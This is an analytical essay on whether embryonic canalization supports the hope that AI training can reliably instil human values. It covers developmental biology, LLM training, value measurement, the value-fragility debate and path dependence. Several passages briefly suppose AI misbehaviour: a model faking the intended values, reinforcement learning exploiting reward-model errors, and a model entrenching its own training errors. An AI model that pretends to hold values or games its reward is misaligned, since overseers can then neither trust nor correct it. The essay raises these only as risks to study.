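# Disanalogies between developmental robustness and value formation in trained AI

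## Canalization in embryos and value formation in AI training

Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance. Eggs of a single species differ in their genes and size and grow at different temperatures, yet most become recognizably normal animals. Some people infer from this that human values, though complex, could also form reliably in an artificial intelligence. They are comparing the growth of an embryo to the training of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Value formation is the process by which a person or a model comes to have stable preferences that guide its choices.

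### From genotype to phenotype

Biologists distinguish what an organism inherits from what it becomes. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026), in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, define the genotype as a type that describes a set of hereditary constituents, chiefly DNA, and the phenotype as a set of characteristics such as size, shape and metabolism. The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced both words in 1909, after breeding experiments with brown princess beans. His mixed stock showed a single spread of bean lengths although it contained five pure-bred lines with different genes and average lengths, which shows that several genotypes can underlie one observable phenotype.

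In 1942 the British embryologist C. H. Waddington named the regularity of development "canalization". *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm* (Surkova, Spirov and colleagues, 2009) quotes his definition: developmental reactions, "as they occur in organisms submitted to natural selection", are in general canalized, which means that they adjust to bring about "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". Waddington (1956) later gave the example of a mass of tissue that turns into either a leg or a wing, and that an experimenter can hardly push into becoming something in between. Buffering is whatever in the system keeps a disturbance from changing the outcome. Sensitivity is how much the outcome changes for a given size of disturbance, so strong buffering means low sensitivity.

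Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a sloping landscape of branching valleys. The ball's progress represents time, and each fork represents a choice between fates, such as nerve or muscle. If something knocks the ball up the side of a valley, it rolls back to the floor. Mitteroecker and Stansfield (2021) explain in *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* that the steepness of the walls represents the strength of canalization. In Waddington's 1957 drawing, the genes lie beneath the landscape, and their interactions shape it. Raju and Siggia (2023) point out in *A geometrical perspective on development* that people use the picture ambiguously, sometimes for a single cell and sometimes for a whole organism, as Waddington did.

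### Returning to a path

Many bodily systems restore a fixed state, a process called homeostasis. For example, hard running raises the carbon dioxide in a person's blood, and the body brings it back down. An embryo is always changing, so after a disturbance it returns to its course of development instead of a fixed state. In *Determinism and Life*, a lecture for a general audience, Waddington called this homeorhesis and called the stable course a chreod. He illustrated the idea with a bar of soap that goes down the drain wherever in the bath it falls. The bath constrains the soap from outside, whereas an embryo must generate its own constraints through feedback among its many parts.

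Mitteroecker and Stansfield turned the idea into an equation for a trait $x$, say the width of a skull, that observers measure at successive ages:

$$x_{t+1}-x_t = c_t-\theta_t(x_t-\mu_t)+\epsilon_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the trait's value on its undisturbed path, $c_t$ is the change in that value from one age to the next, $\epsilon_t$ is a new random disturbance, and $\theta_t$ is the strength of canalization. If $\theta_t$ is 0, disturbances accumulate and the trait wanders from its path. At 0.5, half of any deviation disappears by the next measurement, and at 1, all of it does. Homeostasis is the special case in which $\mu_t$ is constant.

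The equation also shows why a uniform set of adults is weak evidence of buffering. In the simplest continuous version, with a fixed $\mu$, the variance settles at $\sigma^2/2\theta$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbances. A small variance can therefore result from either strong correction or small disturbances. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow the same individuals over time. Mitteroecker and Stansfield did this with human skulls and found that canalization of overall face and skull size halved the variance between children during the first five years of life. The frontal sinuses of the same skulls showed no canalization, so it can differ between traits in the same body.

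Biologists also distinguish types of canalization by the kind of disturbance a trait withstands. As *The phenotypic variance gradient* explains, they test environmental canalization by raising individuals of the same genotype in different environments, and genetic canalization by raising different genotypes in the same environment. *Spontaneous Mutations Decrease Sensitivity of Gene Expression to Random Environmental Variation*, a study of roundworms, uses two corresponding measures. The less variance the environment causes in a trait, the more environmentally canalized it is, and the less variance new mutations cause, the more genetically canalized it is. Some biologists reserve "canalization" for buffering that evolved under natural selection, while others use it for buffering of any origin.

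Buffering has limits. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, kept fruit fly pupae at 40°C for four hours. About a third of the first batch grew wings with one small cross-vein broken or missing, a defect that never appeared in that strain under normal conditions. In the landscape picture, the heat had pushed development over a ridge into a neighbouring valley. Such results are often quite specific. Heat, cold or chemicals can produce phenocopies, which are flies that resemble known mutants. Matsushita and Raju (2026), in *Evolution of phenocopying in a dynamical model of developmental trajectories*, note that changing only the timing of a heat shock changes which phenocopy appears.

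### What stays constant in a fly embryo

Biologists have measured both the disturbance and the outcome in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Early in development, the embryo marks out its future segments along its length. The mother deposits the messenger RNA for a protein called Bicoid at the front tip of the egg, and the protein's concentration falls off exponentially toward the rear. Bicoid helps switch on a set of "gap genes", each active in its own bands. One of them, *hunchback*, is active in the front part of the embryo, up to a sharp border near the middle.

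If that border formed wherever Bicoid fell to a certain concentration, it would shift whenever the Bicoid gradient shifted. Across 88 preserved embryos, Surkova and colleagues found that the point at which Bicoid crossed the critical concentration had a standard deviation of 4.6% of egg length, compared with about 1% for the *hunchback* border. Part of this gap comes from measurement error in preserved tissue. A study of live embryos found a figure nearer 2% for Bicoid, so a twofold reduction is the safer estimate. Eggs also differ in length by 10 to 20%, and the border keeps its relative position even though the Bicoid gradient does not scale with egg length.

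The border stays steady because the gap genes affect one another. Two of them, *Krüppel* and *knirps*, repress *hunchback*. Extra Bicoid pushes the border toward the rear, but stronger repression there limits the shift. In a computer model that took the 88 measured Bicoid gradients as inputs, the border varied by 1.3% of egg length; when the researchers switched off the other gap genes' influence on *hunchback*, it varied by 4.3%. In real mutants, losing either repressor alone did not change the border's variability, but losing both doubled it, from 1.1% to 2.2%. The companion paper, *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, describes the same mechanism in terms of attractors, which are states that a system moves toward from many nearby starting points. Attractors are the mathematical counterpart of Waddington's valley floors.

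### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers normally start the weights at random values. A number called the seed determines these values and the other random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data.

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. The training program compares this with the token that actually follows. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.25, its error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39; at a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69. The program then works out how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction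 that lowers it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and pretraining repeats it over trillions of tokens. What comes out is a base model, which is good at continuing text. As Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cautions, a model that predicts text well is not automatically helpful, truthful or safe.

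Post-training further changes the same weights to shape behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimization uses comparisons in which people or other models mark the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization uses the pairs of answers without a reward model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which aims at a curated answer, from preference optimization, which aims at a ranking of possible behaviours. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones.

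The people who supply examples and comparisons influence the trained model. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was trained with the help of about 40 labelers, most of them English-speaking, whom its developers did not consider representative of its future users. The post-training that used their judgments took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, the model InstructGPT started from.

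Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the whole sequence because its developers published the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) pretrained the larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, and then on long documents. These stages took about 47 days. Fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning took about nine more.

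### What researchers measure as "values"

Nobody can yet determine a model's values from its weights with confidence, so researchers infer them from behaviour. They may ask the model its view on a question, record its choice in a dilemma, or observe how it acts in a situation unlike those in its training. These methods can give different results. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated values diverged from their choices, and one in which their apparent consistency depended strongly on how they were questioned.

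Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined that dependence in 24 models. They ranked 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, once from the models' abstract comparisons and once from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, which removed its weak preferences from the ranking. When the dilemmas offered the same options as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below because they so often declined to choose. Whether a model appears to value truthfulness over privacy therefore depends partly on how the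 questionnaire is designed.

Even consistent answers could be incorrect, and they would not establish a model's motives. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) tested models with methods that economists use on surveys about what people would pay for cleaner water, where no true answer exists to check against. The two newest models passed every test of theoretical validity that Alexander and Kling could score, but they conclude only that such answers are coherent, not that they are correct. Motives are even harder to establish. A model that declines to lie may have a settled preference for honesty, or it may have learned that graders mark lies down. Both explanations predict the same answer in every familiar test and differ only where lying would go unpunished, so behaviour in unfamiliar cases is better evidence of motives than stated stances are.

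### Matching the parts

Put side by side, the two processes line up roughly as follows.

| Embryo | AI training |
|---|---|
| Genome | Training recipe: network design, data mixture, objectives, settings |
| Fertilized egg | Network with random starting weights |
| Developing embryo | Training run |
| Body | Trained model, including its values |
| Mutation | Change to the recipe |
| Heat or poor nutrition | Different seed, errors in the data |
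| Target: a normal body | Target: the values developers intend |

Training data don't fit neatly into the category of either genome or environment. The data mixture resembles part of a genome in that developers choose it in advance, but the network is trained on it one batch at a time, much as an embryo is exposed to its surroundings over time. A batch of wrongly labelled examples could therefore count as a mutation or as a bad environment. The training recipe is also stored outside the network, whereas an embryo's cells contain its genome. Developers can also intervene partway through training in ways that have no counterpart in ordinary embryos. Ettinger and colleagues ran the second stage of Olmo 3's larger model twice in parallel and merged the results, and they repeated each post-training stage with different settings.

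A claim of canalization covers many individuals or many disturbances, but large training runs are too expensive to repeat often. The Olmo team estimates a cost of $2.75 million for the larger model, so one run for each embryo in the Bicoid measurements would cost about $240 million. Researchers can repeat small runs for far less money, but they would then be studying smaller models.

Gradient descent can also be pictured as a ball rolling downhill, but the landscape is different. Its height represents prediction error, or whatever else the current stage of training penalizes, and each dimension is a weight. In Waddington's landscape, the slope represents the pull back toward a normal course of development.

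The last row of the table doesn't show that the two targets come from different sources. A normal body is what most embryos of a species grow into, and an anatomist can examine it directly. Developers set the intended values themselves, and they have to judge from a model's answers and choices whether it has those values.

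## The argument from embryos to AI values

The comparison with embryos is a reply to an older argument that human values are too complex and fragile for an imprecise process to reproduce.

### Complex and fragile values

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people care about many separate things and that a future missing just one of them could be worth almost nothing. His main example is boredom. An AI with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might value everything that people enjoy except conscious experience, and fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is aware of making. Yudkowsky allowed that some omissions would do less damage, but he denied that every capable mind would acquire the missing values by itself. A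 mind has a practical reason to try new things only while this helps it find better options. After that, it can keep repeating the best one.

Complexity and fragility are different properties. Something is complex if a full description of it is long, and fragile if a small change ruins it. A telephone number is short but fails if one digit is wrong, whereas most readers of a long novel hardly notice a few misprints. Yudkowsky treated complexity and fragility as separate claims and used the boredom example to support the second. But anyone who argues from complexity alone has to explain why embryos, which are very complex, so often develop normally.

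Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questioned the fragility claim in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. Grace objected that removing a whole component of value, as the boredom example does, tells us little about smaller errors. A human face without a nose doesn't look normal. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but neural networks that learn from photographs almost never do. In Grace's view, forgetting boredom is likewise the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory, and a system trained on plenty of examples would make subtler mistakes.

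Grace also argued that subtle errors may be harmless. People differ in their values, and would probably still differ after long reflection, so "human values" refers to a range of values rather than a single set. An AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than a stranger with the same power. The harm from an error depends on whether the AI's values are still close enough to human ones, and Grace noted that nobody knows how close is enough. She expected AI values to get closer to human ones with more training data, unless a model understood its situation and only pretended to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

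A simple formula shows how a missing component and a small error can have such different effects. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers value as a product of factors as part of a case that a near-ideal future is fragile. With ten factors, each between 0 and 1,

$$V=v_1\times v_2\times\dots\times v_{10}$$

If one factor falls to 0, so does $V$, as in the boredom example. If one falls from 1 to 0.9, $V$ falls only to 0.9, which supports Grace. But if all ten fall to 0.9, $V$ falls to about 0.35. On this model, a single small error is tolerable, but many small errors together are serious.

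Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, was unimpressed by the generated faces. He wanted to see whether the image a network scored as *most* face-like would look human. An image generator learns what faces are usually like and produces typical ones, while a classifier scores any image for how face-like it is. A program that searches all possible images for the highest score tends to find strange patterns that the classifier wrongly scores as very face-like. Soares worried that an AI acting on learned values would similarly search for the outcome with the highest score, where errors in the scoring do the most harm.

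Grace's defenders replied that image generators don't maximize a score, and that even the most probable output of one well-known generator is an ordinary face. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what developers build. A language model that imitates human answers is more like the generator. Reinforcement learning adds some of the search for high scores, because it strengthens whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The face example also doesn't address the possibility that a model could learn what people value as accurately as a generator learns faces, but might not care about those values or act on them.

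### Fragility as sensitivity

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that fragility measures sensitivity, so anyone asking whether value is fragile has to specify what is disturbed and what process turns the disturbance into an outcome. The same slightly wrong values could be disastrous in an AI that pursues them as hard as it can, but fairly harmless in one that acts cautiously or lets people correct it. Turner thought that many people in the debate were assuming different processes without noticing.

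It also matters whether the disturbance affects an AI's training or its finished values. Let $\delta$ be the size of a disturbance in training, $v$ the values that result, and $W$ the worth of the future that an AI with those values would bring about. If each were a single number, then

$$\frac{dW}{d\delta}=\frac{dW}{dv}\times\frac{dv}{d\delta}$$

Yudkowsky claims that $dW/dv$ is large, meaning that slightly different values lead to a much worse future. The embryo analogy concerns $dv/d\delta$, or how much a disturbance in training changes the values. If training were canalized, this effect would be small, which could make up for a large $dW/dv$. Canalization would not help if training led to the wrong values even without disturbances.

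### The premises of the analogy

The argument runs as follows:

1. Embryos build complex bodies.
2. They do so reliably, despite genetic and environmental disturbance.
3. The cause of that reliability is general, so it can operate outside embryos.
4. AI training shares the cause.
5. Therefore, complex values can form reliably in a trained AI.

Biologists have good evidence for the first two premises. *Robustness in embryo development*, a paper from Caltech, describes it as remarkable that embryos "do not grow into unrecognizable monsters", given how much varies during growth. This evidence shows that complexity does not rule out reliability, but it implies nothing about AI without premises 3 and 4.

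The biologist Steven Frank gives one reason to take those premises seriously. *Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) argues that when a system corrects the errors of its parts, there is less pressure on each part to be accurate. The parts can then vary more, which creates room for new kinds of complexity. If so, robustness can be a source of complexity, which would help explain why the two occur together. Frank connects this process to engineering and to the dense wiring shared by cellular controls and artificial neural networks. The resemblance makes a common cause plausible, but it doesn't show what, if anything, buffers a model's values in particular.

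*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of how premise 3 could fail. Human arms have soft skin and a blood supply mostly because of what evolution could easily build, and a metal arm with an electric motor works without them. Someone who had seen only biological arms might wrongly expect a robot arm to need them too. Yudkowsky and Soares think that kindness also came from the particular way humans evolved. Our ancestors could predict one another by using their own brains as a template, and empathy may have grown out of this shortcut, which a network that starts out with nothing like a human brain can't use.

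The robot arm shows that biological causes of robustness may be specific to biology, but some clearly aren't. Feedback, for example, keeps both a room's temperature steady and an embryo's development on course. Premise 3 therefore has to be judged separately for each proposed cause.

The four main objections to the analogy accept premises 1 and 2 and attack premises 3 and 4:

- Evolution tuned the buffering of embryos over many generations. If that history explains their reliability, the cause isn't general, or at least a training run doesn't share it.
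- Embryos face much the same disturbances as their ancestors did. Developers keep changing how they train models, so buffering that works in one setting may not work in the next.
- Natural selection also filtered the outcomes. Body plans that development couldn't reliably produce tended to disappear, whereas developers can choose a set of values without knowing whether it is reachable.
- Embryos do not reshape their own training. A model whose behaviour affects its later training could strengthen an early error, so even a shared cause of reliability might be too weak.

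Which premise is easier to challenge depends on what a supporter thinks makes embryos robust. Natural selection is general in that it has shaped every species, but nothing quite like it has shaped the training of a new model. Feedback between parts, like the repression that holds the *hunchback* border in place in fly embryos, is easier to imagine in a network, but the supporter would have to find it and show that it acts on values.

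If the objections succeed, they remove a reason for optimism but don't prove that values are fragile. Suppose someone puts the chance that training will produce the intended values at 50%, and raises it to 60% after reading about embryos. If the analogy turns out to be bad, the estimate should go back to 50%. Lowering it below 50% would require separate evidence about AI. Some of the objections could supply such evidence. For example, a model that influences its own training might be dangerous regardless of how AI compares with embryos. Grace's argument from faces also doesn't depend on the analogy, since it is based on what networks have learned rather than on biology.

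### Three questions about robustness

A claim of robustness must specify which property is robust, around which target, and against which disturbance. In the fly embryo, for example, the position of the *hunchback* border stays close to its usual place despite variation in the Bicoid gradient. The border's position is less robust to the loss of both repressor genes.

The claim "this model is robustly honest" also needs to specify a property, a target and a disturbance. The property might be how often the model makes statements it has reason to think false, and the target might be never. The disturbance could be a new random seed, some mislabelled training examples or a user who rewards flattery. A model that was equally honest under 100 seeds might still change a great deal after a week of training on flattering answers. The size of a disturbance also depends on how one measures it. Altering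 one training example in a thousand is a small change by count, but it could have a large effect if all the altered examples concern the same subject.

A toy example shows why the target is a separate question. Developers train a model on a corpus, or collection of text, in which 60% of the relevant passages express opinion A and 40% express opinion B, then ask the model for its opinion many times. If it gives opinion A in 50% of its answers, something has buffered it toward neutrality. At 60% it has copied the corpus, and at 80% it has amplified the majority. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured such amplification in real models. When A is the majority, the paper's score is A's share of the answers minus its share of the corpus, so the three outcomes score −0.1, 0 and +0.2.

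A single corpus can't reveal how sensitive the model is. For that, the developers have to change the mixture and train again. Near an even split, a simple rule covers all three outcomes:

$$y=0.5+s(p-0.5)$$

Here $p$ is opinion A's share of the corpus, $y$ is its share of the answers, and $s$ is the sensitivity. Setting $s$ to 0, 1 and 3 gives $y$ values of 50%, 60% and 80%. But a fourth model might give opinion A 80% of the time regardless of the corpus mixture. With the original corpus, nobody could distinguish it from the amplifying model ($s=3$).

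| Opinion A in the corpus | Buffered toward neutral | Copied | Amplified | Fixed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 65% | 50% | 65% | 95% | 80% |

The model fixed at 80% is as strongly buffered as the neutral one. If the developers wanted neutrality, the 80% model is reliably wrong, and repeating the training run would reproduce the error. However, 50% is not always the right target. Developers who want a model to reflect public opinion, and whose corpus does so accurately, would prefer a model that copies the corpus, and for them buffering toward neutral would be a fault.

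Strong buffering around the wrong target also makes a model harder to correct. When developers add examples of opinion B, whatever cancels accidental disturbances may cancel these deliberate ones too. Embryologists rarely have this problem because the usual outcome of development is also the desired one.

### Path dependence and the choice of valley

So far the toy case has treated training as a single step from corpus to model, but what a network learns early can affect what it learns later. The alignment researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can produce models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations, and structures learned early tend to survive. Different training runs produce similar models when path dependence is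 low, and later stages of training may replace what the model learned earlier.

Hebbar and Hubinger left open which description fits modern networks and thought the answer might vary with the task and the design. They also distinguished consistency between runs, where ten seeds produce ten similar models, from consistency over time, where a model halfway through training already resembles the finished one. A process could have either kind without the other.

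Waddington's landscape helps explain how stability and path dependence can coexist. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a network that enters one of two valleys early in training. Further training undoes a small push, but not one that carries the network over the ridge. Sensitivity is therefore low within each valley and high near the ridge. A researcher who applied only small pushes to finished models would find them robust, and could miss how easily they might have ended up in a different valley.

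Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar pattern in a skill. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On test questions that mixed the two groups, the models' best accuracies ranged from 7% to 50%.

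Most of the models, 216 of them, did badly on the mixed questions and fell in the lowest of four tiers. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each to see whether fine-tuning could change a model's tier. The good and bad models kept their tiers. Only models from the tier just above the bottom varied much, as one would expect near a ridge. Scores on familiar questions were little help in identifying the bad models, which often answered them as well as the good ones did.

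A stronger intervention did move models out of the lowest tier. When Yang and Park trained two bad models to copy the internal representations of a very good one, the bad models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. When the bad models copied the good model's predictions instead, their accuracy stayed at about 7%. The experiment is evidence that an early difference can persist through later training, but the models were tiny and the property was a geometric skill, so it doesn't show whether values form in the same way.

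The order of training data can matter even when the data are identical. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, considers a network that takes one small gradient step on source A and one on source B. The first step moves the weights, which slightly changes the slope that the second step follows. Reversing the order therefore gives different weights, and to a good approximation the difference is

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)$$

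where $\theta_{AB}$ are the weights after A and then B, $\eta$ is again the step size, $g$ is each source's gradient, and $H$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Across four language models, Sweeney used this expression to identify which of two trained models had come from which order in 92% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The trace faded with further training, so some effects of order are temporary.

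Other effects last longer. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), some models trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of pretraining, while others trained on English. At all three model sizes, the models that didn't start with English ended with substantially higher loss on English text. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, models given the same texts in four different orders went through the same phases of learning, and differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. The two results are compatible because data order seems to matter most when a network has little spare capacity for its data. In the first set of experiments, capacity stayed scarce because the amount of data increased with model size.

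Path dependence has both advantages and disadvantages for developers. If early structures persist, a test halfway through training can reveal a lasting problem, and a correction made then may last too, but later corrections can fail. Liu and colleagues found that after an early stage had given a model a strong preference, some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance, whatever mixture of opinions the final stage used. Persistence also makes success harder to copy. A second laboratory's model, trained with nearly the same recipe, could end up in a different valley, and the two models might look alike until someone tested them on something new.

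## Buffering tuned by natural selection over many generations

Today's embryos descend from embryos that grew up and reproduced. Developmental programs that failed in a cold spring, or after a single mutation, tended to disappear along with the animals that carried them. According to the first objection, this selection over many generations made embryos robust. Value formation in an AI has no such history, so the reliability of embryos would be no reason to expect it to be reliable too.

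The objection assumes that natural selection can build buffering, that it built most of the buffering in embryos, and that AI development has nothing equivalent. Biologists have good evidence that selection can build buffering against environmental variation, but they are much less sure that it can build buffering against mutations. Some robustness may also arise without any selection for it.

### How selection favours buffering

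Biologists call selection "stabilizing" when individuals near one best value of a trait leave the most offspring. A population can have the right average and still lose fitness because its members are spread out around it. Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, write the average fitness as

$$\bar m=m_{\max}-k\,(V_G+V_E)$$

where $m_{\max}$ is the fitness of an individual with the best value, $k$ is the strength of selection, $V_G$ is the variance due to genes and $V_E$ is the variance due to small accidents of surroundings and development. A gene that lowers $V_E$ raises the average fitness of its carriers, so it tends to spread. With realistic values of $V_E$, the advantage is large enough that Hermisson and Wagner find it harder to explain why so much environmental variation remains.

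A mutation that made wild Australian blowflies resistant to an insecticide also disturbed their development, so that their left and right sides matched less well. Over later generations, other genes spread that reduced this side effect, and the flies became more symmetrical again. These genes may have spread because they made development steadier or because they did something else useful, but either way the flies evolved buffering against accidents of development.

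The case for genetic canalization is weaker because harmful mutations are rare. Suppose that mutations damaging a trait arise in a fraction $U$ of individuals each generation, and that each one lowers its carrier's fitness by $s$. Selection removes mutants at a rate $s$, so their share of the population, $q$, settles where losses balance new arrivals:

$$sq\approx U$$

The left side is also the average fitness that the population loses to these mutations. A gene that hid their effects completely would therefore give its carriers an advantage of only about $U$, however harmful the mutations were, because more harmful mutations do more damage to each individual but are present in fewer individuals. If $U$ is 1 in 10,000, the advantage is 0.01%. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) points out that selection can act on such an advantage only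 in a population larger than about $1/U$, here 10,000. In smaller populations, chance has more influence than selection on whether the gene spreads.

The environment disturbs every individual in every generation. According to de Visser and colleagues, each generation's new mutations add only about 0.1% to 1% as much variance to a typical trait as the environment does.

Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997), in *A population genetic theory of canalization*, distinguished environmental from genetic canalization and analysed how each could evolve. As Siegal and Bergman (2002) summarize the result in *Waddington’s canalization revisited*, stronger stabilizing selection favours more environmental canalization. It also favours more genetic canalization, but only up to a point, after which it removes so much genetic variation that little remains to buffer.

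A gene can get around this limit if it buffers many others at once, because it benefits from all their mutation rates combined. Genetic buffering can also be a by-product of environmental buffering if the same mechanism handles both. In computer models of RNA, whose function depends on how it folds, the shapes that best withstood random jostling by heat also withstood mutations best. But direct evidence is scarce. Hermisson and Wagner reviewed the experiments and found no convincing proof that genetic buffering had been selected for directly in any organism. One study had measured the effects of new mutations in bacteria before and after a long period of laboratory evolution and found no increase in robustness.

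The objection is therefore best supported for the AI training counterparts of environmental disturbance, such as a different seed or errors in the data. It has less support for changes to the training recipe, the counterpart of mutations, since nobody has shown that embryos tolerate mutations because selection favored that tolerance.

### Robustness as a by-product

The biochemistry of enzymes shows how robustness could arise without selection for buffering. Cells make many substances through chains of enzymes, and adding more of one enzyme helps less and less once the chain is working near its limit. If $A$ is the activity of one enzyme, a simple formula for the chain's output is

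$$F=\frac{A}{A+1}$$

At $A=1$, losing half the enzyme lowers the output from 0.50 to 0.33, a drop of one third. At $A=9$, the same loss lowers it from 0.90 to 0.82, a drop of about 9%. Selection for high output moves cells onto the flat part of this curve, where even a large loss of enzyme does little harm. In 1929 the geneticist Sewall Wright used this idea to explain why one working copy of a gene is often enough. R. A. Fisher thought instead that selection had favoured genes specifically because they hid the effects of mutations. Most biologists came to side with Wright, though some still disagree.

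Siegal and Bergman tested whether something similar could happen in the networks of genes that control development. Each simulated animal had ten genes. A table of numbers $w_{ij}$ recorded how strongly the product of gene $j$ activated or repressed gene $i$, and the activity $s_i$ of each gene changed in steps:

$$s_i(t+1)=f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t)\Big)$$

The function $f$ squeezes the total into a range from −1, fully off, to 1, fully on. Development repeated this step until the activities settled. The settled pattern was the animal's phenotype, and a network that did not settle within 100 steps counted as a failed embryo. A population of 500 reproduced with occasional mutations for 400 generations. To measure sensitivity, Siegal and Bergman replaced one connection at random and recorded how far the settled pattern moved.

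When networks that settled near a particular pattern had the most offspring, sensitivity to mutation fell sharply within a few generations. It fell about as quickly when Siegal and Bergman weakened this selection. It also fell when they removed it and accepted any pattern, as long as the network settled. The patterns then drifted far from the original one. Sensitivity fell even in the most lenient version, in which each pair of parents kept producing offspring until one settled, so that parents who produced many failures had no disadvantage.

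Siegal and Bergman argued that canalization may be an inevitable consequence of complex developmental networks and may need no explanation in terms of selection for a particular body. In their simulation, networks with 75% of the possible connections ended up less sensitive than those with 40%, which ended up less sensitive than those with about 14%. However, the dense networks were not especially robust before they evolved. The share of mutations that left them able to settle rose from 73% to 95% over 400 generations. Every version of the simulation, including the most lenient, discarded networks that failed to settle. The result therefore shows that selection for working development can produce buffering as a by-product, but not that a complex network will be robust without any such selection.

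A later paper, *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (Rünneburger and Le Rouzic, 2016), simulated populations of 5,000 for 10,000 generations. The density of connections in the network had little effect on how much buffering evolved. The frequency and size of mutations mattered much more, and increasing them across the range tested reduced the typical effect of a mutation by a factor of about 60. This fits the theory that selection for genetic buffering depends on how often mutations occur and how large their effects are.

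Rünneburger and Le Rouzic also found that some targets were much harder to buffer than others. When selection held two of a network's six genes halfway between off and on, those two stayed sensitive to mutation. At the end, a mutation typically shifted their activity by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.004 for the genes that were free to drift. Genes selected to be fully on or fully off became strongly buffered. Long selection for an outcome therefore does not guarantee buffering around it.

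Some evidence from real organisms favours a larger role for selection. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026) discusses models in which each gene is either on or off and follows a logical rule. A rule is canalizing in the mathematical sense if one input can determine the output regardless of the others. For example, under the rule "on if A is on, or if B and C both are", switching A on turns the gene on whatever the states of B and C. Canalizing rules become rare among random rules as the number of inputs grows, but they make up almost all the rules in 122 published models of gene networks. Rules in the published models also tend to be ones whose output usually stays the same when one input changes, and Kadelka suggests that evolution may have selected for this stability. However, experts wrote these rules by hand, and a preference for simple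 logic may account for part of the pattern.

### What experiments on Hsp90 revealed

For a long time, the best candidate for a gene that buffers many others was the one for Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, especially under stress. In 1998 Rutherford and Lindquist impaired Hsp90 in fruit flies and saw many kinds of abnormalities, including deformed wings, eyes and legs. Selective breeding could preserve the abnormalities in later generations, which suggested that the flies had carried the responsible genetic variants all along. They proposed that Hsp90 normally hides the effects of such variants, which then appear when stress overloads it. Sato (2018), in *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms*, calls this a breakthrough that led to similar experiments in plants, fish and bacteria.

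Natural selection could also explain why Hsp90 seemed, in these experiments, to make organisms robust to mutation. Suppose 100 new mutations affect a trait, and Hsp90 hides the effects of 30 and enhances the effects of the other 70. If selection then removes 60 of the 70 visible mutations, 40 remain, and 30 of those are hidden. A researcher who now blocks Hsp90 will mostly see hidden variation appear, and may conclude that Hsp90 is a general buffer even though it enhanced the effects of most of the original mutations.

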